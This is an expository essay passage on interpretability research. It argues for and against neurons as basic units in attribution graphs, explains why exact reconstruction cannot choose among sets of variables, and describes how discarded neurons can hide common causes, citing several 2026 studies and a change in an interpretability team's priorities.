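Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine what each neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs keep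 roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

This makes a neuron's outgoing edges easier to interpret than its incoming ones. On a single prompt, the "John" neuron would have one sensible set of causes. But a graph averaged over many prompts would show passwords and the Gospels leading into the same node, and a reader might wrongly think they work together.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so a person can still understand them, but a small circuit for a fact may leave out several other routes to the same answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than keyword search.

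There is also a theoretical argument for using neurons. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors therefore expects it in the residual stream, where a network needs to compress information far more, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, neurons are natural variables for the MLPs, even though residual stream coordinates are not natural variables for the residual stream.

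Still, neurons aren't always the clearest units. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three active neurons, each with several meanings, and no dedicated neuron for "red". Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the color. This is only one example, but it shows how a dictionary might isolate a concept that no single neuron does.

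### Why zero error is not enough

A researcher could include every neuron in the graph instead of choosing which to keep. The graph would then reconstruct every MLP output exactly and omit no common cause within the MLPs. However, it would only be the original network drawn as a diagram, which can be used to predict what the network will do but doesn't help anyone understand why.

Exact reconstruction doesn't even favor neurons over other variables. Take two neurons with activations $p$ and $q$, and suppose a later feature B depends only on $p$, with $B = p$. We could describe the same state with $s = p + q$ and $t = p - q$, which determine $p$ and $q$ exactly. In these variables,

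$$B = 0.5\,s + 0.5\,t.$$

The equation is correct, and changing $s$ while holding $t$ fixed does change B. But the graph now shows two causes where the network uses one neuron, and $q$ appears in both although it has no effect on B. Infinitely many such changes of variables leave zero error, so we can't use the size of the error to choose among them.

Standard evaluations may not be enough to choose between sets of variables either. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions barely changed from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several tests. Choosing variables therefore requires other evidence, such as whether they recur in a second training run and whether changing one of them affects the network as the graph predicts.

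### Omitted variables return when neurons are discarded

To get a readable graph, the researcher has to discard most of the neurons. Their combined contribution to the MLP's output is

$$e = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{discarded}} a_i w_i,$$

which has the same role as a reconstruction error. It can carry a missing path, or affect two of the remaining neurons and make them covary. The important difference is that we know its parts. If $e$ seems to matter, the researcher can bring back individual neurons and trace what drives them.

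In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, or experts, on each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts chosen for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They did not ablate the one expert that runs on every token.

The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons required rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more. A graph of everything a large model needs on one token would therefore be bigger than a small model's.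 A graph for one narrow behavior can be much smaller, as the agreement circuits show.

A small rise in loss on general text doesn't guarantee that any particular edge is accurate. Suppose 1,000 discarded neurons each add 0.01 to a later neuron J when the subject is plural. Together they add 10, although ablating any one of them would have almost no effect. If they also feed another neuron K, they are a hidden common cause of J and K, like the error E in the earlier example. As with the error, one can measure how much of an upstream neuron's effect passes through the discarded neurons by comparing the effect when they are frozen with the effect when they are recomputed.

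### How one research group now sees complete accounts

Anthropic's interpretability team, whose members developed attribution graphs, long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more weight on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes what models do at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes.

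Reconstruction error is at most part of the reason. Lindsey cites a growing need to investigate unwanted behavior in current models and the concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The change is a judgment about where effort is best spent, and it doesn't show that complete graphs are impossible. But it may mean that researchers who know these methods well don't expect a complete graph soon enough for the safety work they have in mind.
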